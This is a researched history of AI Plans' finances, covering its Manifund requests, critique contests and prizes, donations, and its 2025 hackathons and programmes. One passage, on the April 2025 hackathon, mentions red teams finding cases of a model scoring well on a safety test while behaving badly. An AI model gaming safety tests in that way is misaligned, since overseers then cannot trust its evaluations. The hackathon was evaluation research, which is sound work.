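# How AI Plans has been funded: Manifund, donations and other income

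## AI Plans, Manifund and the first request in 2023

AI Plans is a small AI safety organisation that Kabir Kumar founded and directs. On its original website, AI-Plans.com, it collects alignment plans (proposals for making an AI system reliably do what people intend) and asks readers to find flaws in them. It also runs research programmes and Critique-a-Thons, which are timed contests where participants write criticisms of alignment plans and judges award cash prizes.

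In *AI-Plans.com*, a funding request from January 2024, Kumar's team explained how the site ranks plans. Users post critiques that describe a plan's strengths or vulnerabilities, and they vote on the critiques rather than on the plan itself. A plan's score is the total score of its strength critiques minus the total for its vulnerability critiques, so a plan with 12 points of strengths and 20 of vulnerabilities scores −8. Votes count for more when they come from users whose own contributions were well received. The team argued that writing a critique is easier than writing a plan, and voting is easier still, so many people with little time could give useful feedback to a few researchers. The design needs many users, and the main doubt Kumar met when first looking for money was whether they would come.

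The sums in this history are in the thousands of dollars. Kumar's account on Manifund, the website where AI Plans made its early requests, lists three donations of $500, $5,000 and $370, for a total of $5,870. None of that money went to the first request, which Kumar posted in about June 2023.

### How Manifund works

A US charity, Manifold for Charity, runs Manifund as a place where projects ask for money in public and donors give it in public. When it launched its regranting programme in 2023, Manifund compared this side of the site to Kickstarter. A request goes through these steps:

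1. Someone posts a proposal that anyone can read. It describes the project, the team and the planned spending, and it sets a funding goal, the full sum wanted. It can also set a minimum, the least on which the project could start.
2. Readers comment, and donors or regrantors offer money. A regrantor is a person whom Manifund trusts to give away a budget that other donors supplied.
3. Manifund's staff check that the project is legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission. If it is, they approve it.
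4. The money moves into the recipient's Manifund account.
5. The recipient withdraws it and spends it on the project.

Approval in the third step is only a check, since staff routinely approve projects that other people pay for. A large goal on a Manifund page also doesn't indicate a large income. Manifund's *Global catastrophic risks* category page lists the non-profit Evitable at $5,280 out of $1.5 million and several other proposals at $0. Gavin Leech once sought $17,600, with a minimum of $8,000, to repeat a survey of AI safety work, and the regrantor Neel Nanda brought the total up to that minimum.

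Regrantors mattered most to a newcomer in 2023 because they held nearly all the money. The first 14 had between $50,000 and $400,000 each, and most of the pool came from one anonymous donor who gave $1.5 million. Each regrantor could make grants alone but had to publish their reasons. Manifund chose to start regranting in 2023 because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose Future Fund had been a large donor to this field, had collapsed the previous year, and applicants elsewhere were waiting a long time for answers.

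In 2023, Manifund sent $2.06 million to 88 projects, including $1.57 million to 27 technical AI safety projects. The open call, where a stranger like Kumar could post a request, drew 150 projects. About 40 individual donors gave $95,000 through it, an average of about $630 per project. Some open-call projects also got money from regrantors, but Manifund noticed that regrantors generally preferred projects they had sought out themselves. Regrantors were also slow at first. A week after the programme's public launch, Manifund had committed only about $70,000 across six large grants. Austin Chen, who ran Manifund half-time alongside one full-time colleague, guessed that the regrantors were busy, that write-ups took a while and that donors were waiting for each other to go first.

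The programme has continued. In the 2025 round, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, and Manifund set out to raise between $2 million and $5 million for 2026. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants for the 2025 round, made between April 2025 and June 2026, none of them to AI Plans.

### What Kumar asked for

The first request was to fund a three-stage project, a ranked compendium of alignment plans that anyone could contribute to. Kumar thought newcomers to alignment struggled to learn who was working on what, what each plan assumed and where it was weak.

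Stage 1, already under way, was only the compendium. The team was adding up to 1,000 plans along with existing criticisms of them, and users could add more. In Stage 2, plans would be ranked by the total score of their criticisms, and people who had written well-rated criticisms would get more voting weight. Researchers who linked an account from a research site would start with slightly more weight than other users. Criticising a new plan would earn the most points, to encourage people to read new plans. Stage 3 would add monthly cash prizes, one for the highest-ranked plan and one for whoever had earned the most criticism points that month.

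Kumar hoped the prizes would attract talented people who wanted some payment before engaging with alignment research. The prizes were also meant to support an argument about how hard the problem is: money is available for a plan with fewer problems, and nobody has claimed it. But an unclaimed prize is weak evidence of difficulty if the prize is small or few capable people have heard of it.

The budget was in percentages:

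| Use | Share |
|---|---|
| Developer | 20% |
| Quality tester | 10% |
| Moderators | 20% |
| Prize fund | 20% |
| Lawyer | 15% |
| Red team (people who attack a plan or system to find its faults) | 15% |

Of every $1,000 raised, $650 would have paid people to build, test, moderate or attack, $200 would have gone to prizes and $150 to the lawyer. The lawyer was to set up a non-profit, write terms and conditions for the Stage 3 prizes and deal with European data protection law, so AI Plans evidently did not yet have the legal form it wanted.

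The budget had no line for outreach or for Kumar. *Brief summary of ai-plans.com*, which AI Plans posted on the discussion site LessWrong in 2023, gives slightly different reasons for funding. The money would free the founder's time for hosting, design and outreach, and let the founder pay the developer and tester who were already working. It is unclear how the percentage budget would cover the founder's time. Spending a fifth of the money on moderators also seems premature for a site with few users, and the budget set aside nothing for recruiting users.

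One LessWrong reader doubted the premise. The reader said that it takes a long time to understand who is doing what in computer science too, because many people are doing complicated work, and that nobody should expect to fix that in a few months. In response, the summary's author said the site would help people get an idea of the field, rather than understand it. This more modest service could still plausibly help a newcomer.

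In the request, Kumar warned that if a plan at the top of the leaderboard looked promising, someone wealthy but incautious might spend heavily on using it to build a superintelligent AI. The ranking would measure how a plan had fared against the site's critics, and such a person could mistake a high rank for evidence that the plan was safe.

### The application to Lightspeed Grants

Kumar reported having no other funding so far, but having applied to Lightspeed Grants. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, ran this fast grant round, with the investor Jaan Tallinn as its main funder. The round had a budget of $5 million and took applications for $5,000 to $5 million over 30 days, up to 6 July 2023. This report dates Kumar's request to about June because of that application window.

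No decision on the application is public. The best evidence is a table of Lightspeed's awards, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), another grant programme backed by Tallinn, published alongside its own. Lightspeed's recommendations came to $9.62 million, for about 95 recipients, and neither AI Plans nor Kumar is among those listed. The fund said the table covered most of the recommendations, so an award could be missing from it. But AI Plans also left Lightspeed out when it listed its past funding in January 2024. Either Lightspeed turned the application down or Kumar never completed it.

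A refusal would have been the usual result. Lightspeed received about 600 requests, worth some $150 million at the applicants' preferred amounts, and granted about 6% of that. One evaluator judged that $15 million to $20 million of the requests deserved funding by the standards of earlier rounds, roughly twice what the round gave out. Manifund itself asked Lightspeed for regranting money that year, without success. But the round did fund shared reference material, giving $99,000 to Stampy's AI Safety Info, a public question-and-answer site that explains the field to newcomers.

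### Chen's refusal and Kumar's reply

Chen, a Manifund regrantor with a budget of $50,000, was "pretty skeptical" that people would use the site much and declined to fund it because of the cold start problem. The site needed researchers to post plans and critics to respond, but neither group would come without the other. Chen argued that getting past this takes either connections or a record of earlier successes, and that Kumar had not established either. Chen left open whether the idea was good, since even a good idea would fail without a critical mass of users.

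The blunt advice that followed was that Kumar should concentrate on becoming a better software developer and apply for internships and jobs, and that anyone set on doing something for AI safety could write criticisms of individual plans and post them on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Posting there would have avoided the cold start problem with little effort, since the forum already had readers. It would have shown whether anyone wanted the criticisms, though it would not have produced a ranking.

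Chen knew the cold-start problem first-hand. Manifund ran a market in impact certificates, which are shares in a charitable project that pay out if the project later wins a prize. The market needed founders, investors and prize-givers to join at the same time, and at the end of 2023 Chen and a colleague listed cold start among its difficulties. Chen was also open to funding strangers. Half of Chen's budget that year went to projects from the open call, including Neuronpedia, a website then built around a game, which received its first funding, $2,500, in July 2023. DeepMind and Anthropic now use its tools. Since Chen would sometimes back an early website that needed users, the lack of a track record probably weighed heavily in Kumar's case. Manifund's later rule for its regrantors, "Fund people, not projects", fits this explanation.

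Chen also named what might change the verdict: substantial interest, in the form of "hundreds of users, or a few very passionate users".

Kumar answered that Kristen Carlson, an alignment researcher, liked the site and had found several papers through it, and that Tom Everitt of DeepMind, Dan Hendrycks of xAI and Roman Yampolskiy were interested. He said that less than a week of writing to researchers had turned up four who were "very interested". One was posting his own plans, another had asked the team to post a plan, a third was writing a plan for the site, and the fourth, Jonathan Ng, had joined the team. The head of the research organisation Apart was also interested, the creator of aisafety.careers wanted to connect the two sites, and Kat Woods had said on a call that she really wanted the site to exist. Kumar had met only two sceptics, who thought either that alignment is impossible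 or that nobody can judge a plan without testing it.

This was a good reception for a week's work, but most of it does not bear on Chen's doubt. It is easy to tell a founder that a site sounds valuable, and all of these reports came through Kumar. Two people on the list had clearly used the site, Carlson and the researcher posting his own plans, and Ng had joined the team. Kumar gave no count of visitors or accounts. Nearly everyone in the reply was an author or reader of plans, and Kumar did not describe any of them writing criticisms, which the site depended on. Hendrycks was himself a Manifund regrantor and later directed $190,000 to a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, while Kumar's first request received nothing from anybody. He may never have seen the request, though, and he could have liked the site without thinking it the best use of a grant.

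Later figures are better evidence that people used the site, but the number of plans is a poor measure of use because the team was adding at least 20 a day in the summer of 2023, when the site had over 50. In a later request, also titled *AI-Plans.com*, the team reported over 180 plans and more than 110 submissions to its first two contests. The submissions show people doing the work that Chen doubted they would do, but the contests offered prizes, and one person could submit several entries. By January 2024, the team reported over 100 plans and over 150 critiques. If those figures are right, the site had an average of one or two critiques per plan, which is few for a ranking based on the sum of many votes. Chen still approved that month's request and praised the improvement in the site.

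## Prize money and larger requests, July 2023 to early 2024

About a month after Chen turned down the first request, Kumar posted a much smaller one on Manifund, for $500. All of the money would go to prizes at the first Critique-a-Thon, a ten-day contest due to start on 1 August 2023. Kumar called the contest and the website "unfunded passion projects" in the request and wrote that the $500 would be their first outside money.

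A contest was a sensible way to address the cold start problem. The team had already posted about 100 plans and needed only critics, and prizes on a fixed date gave critics a reason to take part at the same time. Kumar thought the most likely causes of failure were low turnout and poor entries, but he didn't expect either because at least ten people had joined on the day of the announcement.

### The $500 prize fund

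First place would earn $200, second place $125 and third place $75, and two honourable mentions would earn $50 each. These prizes would use the whole $500, leaving nothing for judges or organisers.

Commenting on the request, Anton Makiievskyi thought regrantors should find it easy to approve and advised Kumar to set a higher goal for the prizes. Kumar replied that at least 13 people were coming "with no prize at all" and that a small goal gave the best chance of having some prize. Kumar was willing to enlarge the fund if others wanted to add money, but said that past some point it might make more sense to pay the judges. The request's web address contains the words "300 prize fund", so Kumar may have started at $300 and raised the figure. The early sign-ups are weak evidence that people would have come without a prize, since AI Plans had proposed the $500 fund when it announced the contest.

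Chen approved the request as within Manifund's scope and unlikely to do harm. Chen also praised Kumar's energy and looked forward to a retrospective on the event. By the time Kumar replied, the contest had already produced critiques, so it probably began before the prize money was certain.

In the first two days of the contest, participants compiled a list of ways alignment plans can go wrong. Over the next two days, each person picked a few plans and labelled up to five vulnerabilities in each, giving evidence from the plan and their confidence as a percentage. Participants then debated in pairs for four days, one defending the labels and the other questioning them, and swapped sides after the first day. In the last two days, they looked for faulty logic and missing evidence in their partners' arguments. Kumar told Chen that several people had found the list of vulnerabilities useful and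 wondered why nobody had made one before, and the next contest opened with work on improving it.

Afterwards, Kumar reported in *Looking for judges for critiques of Alignment Plans* that participants had submitted and refined more than 40 critiques, and that 11 finalised ones were left to judge. Peter Park, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, and Aishwarya G, who taught AI governance courses at BlueDot Impact, had helped judge, along with some independent researchers. Kumar was still looking for more judges. The plan had allowed one week for judging. Qualified judges seem to have been harder to find than entries, and AI Plans did not set aside money to pay judges in any of its 2023 requests or prize announcements.

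The prizes were small for the work involved. Kumar had counted 20 participants before the start, so the fund came to $25 each for up to ten days of effort, or about $12 per critique.

Kumar's Manifund account lists the $500 as a donation to the prize fund, with no donor named, followed by a withdrawal of the same amount. In both of its later requests, AI Plans credited $500 for the first contest to a donor it called AI Safety Strategy. This is almost certainly the same money, because the whole prize fund was $500. AI Plans later showed new entrants the winning critiques from August as examples, but no list of who won which prize or record of payments to winners has turned up.

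### The September contest and the $10,000 request

AI Plans doubled the prize fund to $1,000 for its second contest, in September 2023. It offered $400, $250 and $150 for the first three places and $100 for each of two honourable mentions. Participants now had to look for strengths in the plans as well as vulnerabilities.

Between that contest and the next one in December, the team asked for $10,000 in a new Manifund request. Most of it would pay developers and the team to maintain and update the site and do outreach, and the rest would go to prizes. The team gave no figure for either part. Outreach was a useful addition, since the percentage budget in Kumar's first request had left it out.

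The case for the money was also stronger than it had been in the summer. The team could name four advisers:

- Park, who had judged the first contest;
- Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who headed the AI unit at the French organisation EffiSciences;
- Linda Linsefors, a co-founder of the research programme AI Safety Camp;
- Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscience researcher who had entered the first contest.

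Student societies from the universities of Edinburgh, Warwick and Victoria were going to join the next contest. The team thought failure was unlikely and named a sudden health crisis in a key member as the most likely cause. It didn't mention the risk that people would stop taking part, which Kumar had put first in July.

To support its optimism, the team wrote in the request that submissions had grown by 75% "with each round", from over 40 in the first contest to over 70 in the second. Going from 40 to 70 is a 75% increase, but a single increase can't establish a rate that repeats. The prize fund had also doubled in the meantime, so submissions grew more slowly than the money on offer.

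These submissions may have come from only a few people. With about 20 participants in August, 40 critiques would average two each. Someone who had entered the contest before December's, and who admitted to probably being biased in AI Plans' favour, wrote that engagement had been very low. They gave this as a reason to enter, since anyone with a few hours to spare could "make some easy money". Engagement could have been low despite the 70 entries if a small group wrote most of them.

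The $10,000 request probably raised nothing. Kumar's account has no matching donation, and Manifund's staff posted no comment approving the request. When AI Plans listed its earlier funding in January 2024, it mentioned no money from this request.

William Baird, who describes himself as an AI safety advocate, is the only person known to have commented on the $10,000 request. He thought the site offered researchers an efficient way to compare plans and let observers see how close anyone was to solving alignment. His Manifund profile shows a $370 deposit from about the time of that comment, and a $370 donation to AI-Plans.com from about the time of a later comment on the January request. He may have offered the money to the $10,000 request first and moved it when that request closed, but this is a guess because the profile gives only rounded dates.

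### The December contest

AI Plans announced its third contest in *Critique-a-Thon of AI Alignment Plans*. The prizes again totaled $1,000, now split between two stages. In the first stage, which ran until 16 December 2023, participants added critiques to the site. The three who added the most would win $100, $60 and $40, not counting critiques that other users had voted below zero. Over the next two days, pairs debated whether a critique was right, swapped sides and wrote up the result. The three best write-ups would win $400, $250 and $150.

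Paying people by the number of critiques they posted was a cheap way to fill an empty site, but it also encouraged them to write many quick ones. The filter depended on other users reading and voting, and the site had few users. The prize presumably accounts for some of the critiques the team counted in January, so that total is a poor guide to how many people would have written critiques unpaid.

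The judging panel was clearly better than August's. It included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Ramana Kumar, a researcher at DeepMind, Park, Segerie, and a researcher at a major AI lab who judged anonymously. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, agreed to judge how well entries communicated. The judges didn't see who had written each critique, and Park declined to rate a critique of a paper by his own mentor.

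AI Plans published the critiques and marks in *Review of Alignment Plan Critiques*. Most judges gave one mark out of ten for accuracy and another for communication, but Soares usually gave a single rating. The published averages for first and third place match a simple mean of all the marks, so a judge who gave one mark had half the influence of a judge who gave two.

| Place | Winner | Plan or paper criticised | Mean score | Announced prize |
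|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Lorenzo Venieri | DeepMind paper on learning from human preferences | 7.5 | $400 |
| 2nd | NicholasKees and Janus | Cyborgism | 6.9 | $250 |
| 3rd | Momom2 and AIPanic | OpenAI paper on weak-to-strong generalisation | 6.286 | $150 |

Venieri's entry is an example of the work the prizes funded. A common way to train a language model on human preferences is to build a second model that predicts which answers people will like, then train the first to score well on those predictions. The DeepMind paper proposed a method that doesn't need the second model. Venieri argued that this avoids several known faults, including a tendency to fit the preference data too closely, but probably makes it harder to find out why the trained model behaves as it does. Ramana Kumar gave the critique 9 for both accuracy and communication. The anonymous judge gave it 5 for accuracy, and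 found a lot of useful information but also several false or ungrounded claims.

The judges disagreed more sharply about the third-placed critique, which covered OpenAI's experiments in training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. It faulted the paper for relying on chess, which the critics thought was too narrow a task to show much. Ramana Kumar gave the critique two scores of 9, while Soares gave it a 2, called it superficial and thought it was wrong about chess.

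Soares gave low scores throughout, with 5 for Venieri's critique and 2 or 3 for most of the others. He usually complained that critics hadn't asked how a method would fare with AI systems much more capable than today's. Segerie's comments were generally kinder, though he called one entry "a pretty bad critique". AI Plans attracted serious judges to a contest with $1,000 in prizes, but the critiques didn't reliably satisfy them.

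The results list winners only for the write-ups, so $200 of first-stage prizes has no known recipients. According to the results, prizes "will be awarded", but as with the August contest, no record of the payments has been found.

### The January 2024 request

The next Manifund request, in January 2024, raised $5,370. The team planned to spend it on pay for its members and contest prizes, again without saying how much would go to each. It named four co-founders: Kumar as director, Nathan for quality and project management, Koi for security and server-side development, and Marvel as a developer. Six developers had joined, and the team said a shortage of talent no longer held development back. They were rebuilding the site so that users could critique the critiques and annotate a plan without opening an account on another service.

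The total came from two donations. Baird gave $370 and praised the site for clearly listing possible plans and their vulnerabilities. Kumar's account shows the other $5,000 without a donor's name, but it almost certainly came from Greg Colbourn, the only other backer who wrote in support of the request.

Colbourn supported the site because it helped illustrate that there are "basically no viable AI Alignment plans for avoiding doom with short timelines", that is, if very powerful AI arrives soon. Colbourn concluded that the world needs a pause or moratorium, and was also impressed by the team's progress over the previous few months.

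This is an unusual reason to fund a site whose stated aim was to speed up alignment research, though the first use the team gave for the site was showing how many vulnerabilities current plans have. It also avoids much of Chen's original objection, because a public list of flawed plans could help someone argue for a pause even if few researchers used it to improve their work.

However, the list is a limited argument for a pause. Critics can find faults in almost any plan, especially when there is a prize for it, and those faults may be fixable. The site let authors choose which critiques to address and then post a new version. To show that no plan is viable, the critiques would have to identify problems that the authors can't fix. Judging by Soares's marks, few of the December critiques did.

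Chen agreed with Colbourn that AI Plans had made good progress, and gave the site's design as an example. Chen also liked some of the December judges, naming Soares and Tetraspace. Kumar pointed out that Tetraspace had been a participant, and said the design still needed a lot of work. Chen's comment did not mention the number of users, which had been the main objection in June. Chen approved the request but evidently did not donate, since Kumar's account shows no further donation to it.

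### The private gift and the overall account

In its January request, the team also disclosed that an unnamed private donor had given £4,000 (about $5,000, by its estimate) outside Manifund. Of this, $2,000 went towards prizes for the second and third contests and the rest towards developing the site.

The £4,000 gift was probably separate from the $5,000 donated on Manifund, though the two are close in size. The $5,000 was given in response to a request in which the team said it had already received and allocated the £4,000. If the gifts were separate, AI Plans received about $10,870 between the summer of 2023 and early 2024, but if they were the same money, the total would be $5,870.

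The date of the gift is less clear. The $10,000 request, written after the September contest, listed only the $500 from AI Safety Strategy as past funding. Either the team left the gift out, or the donor gave it later and part of it covered prizes that AI Plans had already promised. If the donor gave it later, AI Plans advertised $1,000 in prizes in September before it had the money.

The three contests offered $500, $1,000 and $1,000, a total of $2,500. The donation for the first contest and the $2,000 from the private gift add up to the same amount, so the 2023 prizes could be paid in full without the January donations.

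| Request or gift | Sought | Received | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize fund, July 2023 | $500 | $500 | Prizes for the first contest |
| Site and prizes, autumn 2023 | $10,000 | None on record | None |
| Private donor, by January 2024 | Unknown | About $5,000 | $2,000 for prizes, about $3,000 for the site |
| Team and prizes, January 2024 | No figure found | $5,370 | No account found |
| **Total received** | | **About $10,870** | **$2,500 for prizes, about $3,000 for the site** |

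About 23% of the money is known to have gone to prize funds and about 28% to the site. The remaining 49% is the $5,370 from the January request, which Kumar withdrew from Manifund in full. No account of how AI Plans spent it has turned up.

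## Volunteers, sponsors and paid services, 2024 to 2026

As of December 2026, Kumar's Manifund account shows no donations after the $5,370 of early 2024. He kept commenting on other projects on the site, and in about January 2025 he criticised the research organisation Epoch AI for not disclosing its OpenAI funding clearly from the start.

The account covers only Manifund, so AI Plans may have had other money. Kumar's public posts from these years describe appeals and applications for funding but no successful grant, and the pages for AI Plans' main events name no cash sponsor. Another funder may still have made a grant that neither the posts nor the event pages mention. The available sources mostly document unpaid work, along with several attempts to sell products or services.

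### Hackathons on small budgets

In 2025, AI Plans moved from written critiques to alignment evaluations, which test whether an AI model acts on the values its developers intended. It held an online hackathon on these evaluations from 25 January to 2 February. The announcement, *Join the AI Alignment Evals Hackathon*, included a call for sponsors, mentors and judges. AI Plans later listed an evaluation startup (HUD Evals), a non-profit and a student society among its past partners, but didn't say whether any of them gave money.

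A second hackathon ran from 26 April to 3 May. The event page, AI-Plans' *AI Alignment Evals Hackathon* (2025), lists three $50 prizes. One was for the "red team" that found the most cases of a model scoring well on a safety test while behaving badly. The other two were for "blue teams", one for the best new test and one for the test that caught the most red-team tricks. The prizes totalled $150, compared with the $1,000 AI Plans had offered at each of its last two contests in 2023.

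The larger commitment was to refund each team up to $50 for computing costs. The page shows 159 attendees, and teams could have two to five members. If everyone had joined a team and every team had claimed the full amount, the refunds would have totaled between $1,600 and $4,000. AI Plans has published no total, but the real figure was probably much lower, since many people who sign up for a free online event do little at it.

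The small prizes evidently didn't deter people from taking part, and the work seems to have been good for the money. A workshop at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted a paper that one team developed from its project. James Hindmarch, who runs the training programme ARENA and was a guest judge, called some of the evaluations "incredibly impressive" given the budget and time. AI Plans chose which praise to publish, so the accepted paper is better evidence of quality.

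AI Plans then held a Law-a-Thon in London and online on 25 and 26 October 2025. It paired lawyers with technical researchers to work out who should pay when an AI system causes harm. According to the announcement, *AI Safety Law-a-Thon*, technical researchers could attend for free, with an optional contribution of £5 to £40 for those coming in person. They had to apply for a "subsidized ticket", which suggests that lawyers paid something, though the price is unknown. The venue was the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared workspace for AI safety, but the terms of its use are also unknown. The event page, AI-Plans' *AI Safety Law-a-Thon*, lists 140 attendees and names five expert advisers who would judge the work, but mentions no cash prize.

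Much of the recruiting cost nothing. The organiser, Katalina, explained in *AI Safety Law-a-Thon* that most of the lawyers came through Katalina's professional network or had seen the event in professional groups and newsletters. More than 45 lawyers signed up within about two days of the launch, when the event still needed at least 40 more technical people. This was Katalina's first project with AI Plans, so the supply of lawyers depended on a new volunteer rather than on anything the organisation had built up.

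### The Moonshot Alignment Program

The Moonshot Alignment Program gives the clearest view of AI Plans' finances in this period. The research programme was planned for 2 August to 6 September 2025. Small teams would look for ways to give AI models values that would still hold in far more capable systems, with each member working at least ten hours a week. Taking part was free, and 298 people applied.

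Eleven volunteers organised the programme. They designed and coded its web pages, publicised it and wrote guides to each research area. A few months earlier, Kumar had publicly asked for money to pay himself and the other organisers, predicting more than 200 sign-ups. Applications exceeded that forecast, but no donor is known to have answered the appeal.

AI Plans hoped to earn some money from a closing demo day, an online poster session combined with a job fair. According to the programme's official page, *Moonshot Alignment Program*, charges for the poster evening would cover costs and participant stipends. It is unclear how large the stipends were meant to be or whether anyone received one. The figures below, taken from the public announcement and the team's planning notes, are plans and asking prices, not income.

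| Item | Planned amount | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Company booth at the job fair | $200 | One startup interested, apparently at $20 |
| 15-minute company talk, booth included | $2,000 | No buyer known |
| Visitor ticket | €5 early, €10 later | No sales figure |
| Online venue | About $3 per person | No total |
| YouTube promotion | $300 | No record of payment |
| Pay for Kumar | $500 or $1,000 | No record of payment |

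The public announcement listed a booth at €200 and a talk at €2,000. Companies could also get a booth by giving computing credits or software discounts to between 10 and 50 teams.

One booth sold at full price would have covered the demo day's venue for 66 people, and two more would have paid for a video about the programme by the presenter of a technical YouTube channel with about 28,000 subscribers. The team planned to give away some tickets if donations passed $2,000. Only if more came in would it pay Kumar, and then the volunteers who had helped most. The higher salary of $1,000 would have worked out at $5 an hour for five weeks of full-time work, not counting the months of preparation.

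The only recorded response from a possible sponsor came from an AI security startup, which was interested in a booth for $20, a tenth of the asking price, though the figure may be missing a zero. Unclear attendance figures may have weakened the sales pitch. A draft letter to companies claimed more than 500 highly qualified participants at past events, while other drafts gave just over 150 sign-ups for each of the previous two. The larger number may include earlier contests, but a careful sponsor would have wanted to know how many people had actually taken part.

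#### Why it started late

An early draft invitation gave 26 July as the start date, but the public date was 2 August. Kumar later said that the programme began two weeks late, mostly because of a promise to give personalised feedback to the first 300 applicants. There were 298 applications, so the promise covered all of them.

Kumar had expected to hand much of this work to more technical teammates. But a reviewer also had to communicate well, know what alignment research requires, want to do the job and have several hours free each day. Kumar concluded that only he met all these conditions, so he reviewed the applications alone. At ten minutes each, 298 reviews would take about 50 hours.

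A teammate had built a tool to rank applicants with a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that turns comparisons between pairs of candidates into an overall ranking. Kumar suspected the tool was too complicated but didn't want to discourage someone who was working for free. The team lost several days fixing it before Kumar found that reviewing applicants by hand was faster.

The research guides were also late, because writing even an introductory one took far more reading and mathematics than the team had expected. The planning notes described the guides as a great strength because they would let AI Plans take on more people without more mentors. In practice, the programme came to depend on both the guides and Kumar's time.

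Kumar blamed poor planning and the difficulty of delegating judgement, and didn't mention a lack of money. Money would probably have helped with part of the problem, because a salary can buy several hours a day from a qualified reviewer, and it is easier to tell an employee than a volunteer to drop a pet project. But money would not have made the promise to 300 people sensible, and Kumar could have avoided that promise without spending anything.

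The programme did go ahead. Kumar reported some good talks and strong applicants, and said at least one team was working well enough that he felt he was interrupting when he joined its call. Overall, he thought the marketing had gone fairly well but that he had run the event "extremely badly". If the demo day stayed on 6 September, a mid-August start would have left the teams about three weeks instead of five. No account of the demo day has turned up, so there is no evidence that AI Plans sold any tickets, booths or talks.

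For later events, Kumar planned to prepare for at least three months and to promise much less. The first 50 applicants would get free feedback, and up to 50 more could buy it for $10 each. The fee would bring in at most $500, but it would also limit the work.

### Kumar on pay and fundraising

Kumar has written openly about money in short public posts. Most are hard to date exactly, but their details place the main ones in 2025.

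After Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025, Kumar wrote that he was surprised people would pay for his advice. He had been helping people and businesses with their research for free. When one of them asked for more of his time, he proposed $15 an hour, and the client agreed and was happy with the result. Kumar then nervously raised the price on his booking page to $50. Gemini's suggested price was $200 to $400, which a reader thought was reasonable. Kumar hasn't said how many clients followed. At $50 an hour, he would need about 107 paid hours to match what the January 2024 request raised.

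Kumar told a reader that he had not been paid for leading research teams because that work was for AI Plans. He connected this to his reluctance to ask for money. When he did ask, he tried to request as little as he could. He was comfortable seeking good salaries for teammates but not for himself. He also disliked long applications and the exaggeration he saw in other people's.

This fits the deliberately small prize request of July 2023. It also makes the lack of later grants harder to interpret. Funders may have judged AI Plans a poor use of money, or AI Plans may have applied rarely or asked for too little to pay anyone.

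In another post, probably from the second half of 2025, Kumar wrote that he had earned more in about three months at a call centre than in two or more years in AI safety. He gave no figures, but this suggests that his personal income from AI safety over that time was a few thousand pounds at most.

Kumar described one serious application, to a funding round run by Nonlinear, which was co-founded by Kat Woods, an early enthusiast for AI-Plans.com. The application took many hours, including time spent collecting testimonials. Nonlinear advertised that it would send applications to more than 50 donors, but Kumar had to write in to confirm that it had received his, and no donor asked a question in the document set up for questions. The emails he mentioned were from 3 April and 1 May, most likely in 2025. He suspected that no donor saw the application, and he advised others not to apply. The lack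 of questions is weak evidence for his suspicion, since donors could have read the application and decided not to fund it.

In other, undated posts, Kumar complained more broadly that funders of alignment research rewarded credentials and membership of the right social circle over merit, and that they looked for a particular way of talking without admitting it. He acknowledged that he couldn't say exactly what language they wanted. He preferred applying to venture capital investors because they asked plainly how a project would make money and what proof there was. He evidently had some experience of applying to them, but no investment in AI Plans is on record.

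Kumar's remedy was to make grant applications anonymous and ask applicants for predictions that funders could check later. A reader objected that an applicant's past work is some of the best evidence a funder has, and that a prediction could discourage people from changing a plan that wasn't working. The objection is strong, and anonymity would have prevented AI Plans from citing its hackathon results, which were its best argument by 2025. Kumar's other suggestion, that funders pay for useful work after it is finished, suits a group like his better. It would reward people who had managed without a grant, though someone would still have to cover the costs in the meantime.

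### Courses for company lawyers

By late 2025, Kumar was also drafting a course on alignment evaluations for AI Plans. He intended to charge for it but give free access to people who couldn't afford it. He described the draft as highly incomplete, and no price or launch date is known.

In the latest plan found, Kumar proposed a different set of courses, which would teach company lawyers to sue AI firms and negotiate better contracts with them. The plan appears in an undated advertisement for a co-founder, apparently written after the October 2025 Law-a-Thon. He hoped successful lawsuits would change legal precedent and make it harder for AI companies to raise money for training new models. The courses would also encourage businesses to keep better internal records, which might reveal early signs of dangerous AI behaviour. Alignment research had become a much lower priority.

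There is a plausible market for this. When promoting the Law-a-Thon, Kumar argued that OpenAI's standard business contracts put almost all liability on the customer, so companies have a financial reason to learn about the risks. The quick response from lawyers suggests some interest. One alignment researcher doubted that the field had much to offer lawyers, because it focuses mainly on human extinction, where legal liability makes little sense. But the Law-a-Thon's exercises dealt with more ordinary harms that a company's lawyers are far more likely to face, such as a deployed system that discriminates.

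But a weekend event is weak evidence of what lawyers will pay for a course. Kumar wrote that AI Plans was still making the courses, and the advertisement included no price, customers or sales figures. There is no evidence that the courses have earned anything.

The January 2024 request had named four co-founders, but Kumar was now looking for a new one. Candidates would start with a week's trial, and he was willing to drop the courses if a new co-founder had a better idea for reducing the risk from AI. He offered $200 to anyone who recommended a person he then worked with for two weeks, provided that both enjoyed it and felt they had done good work.
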